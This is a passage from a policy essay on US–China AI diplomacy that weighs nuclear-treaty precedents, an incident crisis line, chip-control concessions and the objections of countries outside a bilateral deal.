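Civilian AI is also difficult to separate from military AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure the difference between the uranium used in most power reactors, which contains 3 to 5 percent U-235, and the uranium used in weapons, which typically contains about 90 percent. AI has no equivalent measurement, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can find the same flaws for an army. A treaty could ban particular uses, but inspectors would then need to see what users ask a model to do, and hospitals and armies would both refuse to show them.

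The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly restrains countries that do not have nuclear weapons, whereas the United States and China both build frontier AI models. The US–Soviet arms treaties, in which each side agreed to cut its own forces and allow inspections of them, are better precedents for limits between the two countries. The NPT is a closer model for what either power might offer other countries.

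### Whether talks help a rival catch up

Some analysts suspect that China uses talks to gain time. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor in Taiwan, thinks Beijing's aim at the 2026 summits was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand*. In September, Trump said that new guardrails could endanger US leadership.

This objection is weak against a crisis line, which doesn't slow any lab or teach anyone how to train a model, but it is much stronger against a limit on training. If the leader stops at the limit, a rival eight months behind catches up eight months later, and the lead disappears for as long as the limit lasts. The United States would still have more compute, though, so with equally capable models it could run several times as much AI as China.

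The greater danger may be what the US concedes to keep the talks going. Roytburg reports that loosening US chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group counts an easing of the technology embargo among China's gains, according to Daily Sabah. A US president who wants a successful summit could delay a blacklisting or approve a sale that would otherwise look unwise.

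Diplomacy only partly restrained US technology controls in 2026. Washington released its rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen summit, but kept its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies suspended to preserve the trade truce. In September the two governments announced the incident channel alongside a $30 billion tariff arrangement and the loan of two pandas. If the truce collapses, officials may stop answering the line when they most need it. The governments could reduce this danger by separating the channel from trade.

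### Whether two powers would shut out the rest

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could also protect their lead over other countries. At the Security Council, Pakistan, which helped found WAICO, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If the two powers banned open release of strong models, a clinic in Lahore would lose a free model without having a say in the decision. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue told the same meeting that control by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI.

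The strength of this objection depends on the agreement. A crisis line takes nothing from Pakistan and lowers the risk of a conflict that would harm it. Shared tests could even help if the two powers published the results. The objection is stronger against joint limits on open models, because these would mostly burden people in other countries. Both powers also have vetoes in the Security Council, so if they agreed, they could try to make their bargain binding on all states, as the Council did with Resolution 1540.

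As a compromise, the two AI powers could agree on a first text and let other countries amend it before it took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with the NPT. They presented identical drafts in 1967, and other countries then won changes, including the promise to negotiate on disarmament. Countries without frontier labs would have good reason to ask for guaranteed access to models, shared incident warnings and help with their defences.

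A limit agreed between the two powers would not bind a lab in France or the United Arab Emirates, and as costs fall, more such labs will be able to reach any fixed level of capability. The agreement might hold for a few years, but after that it would depend on countries that had no part in writing it.
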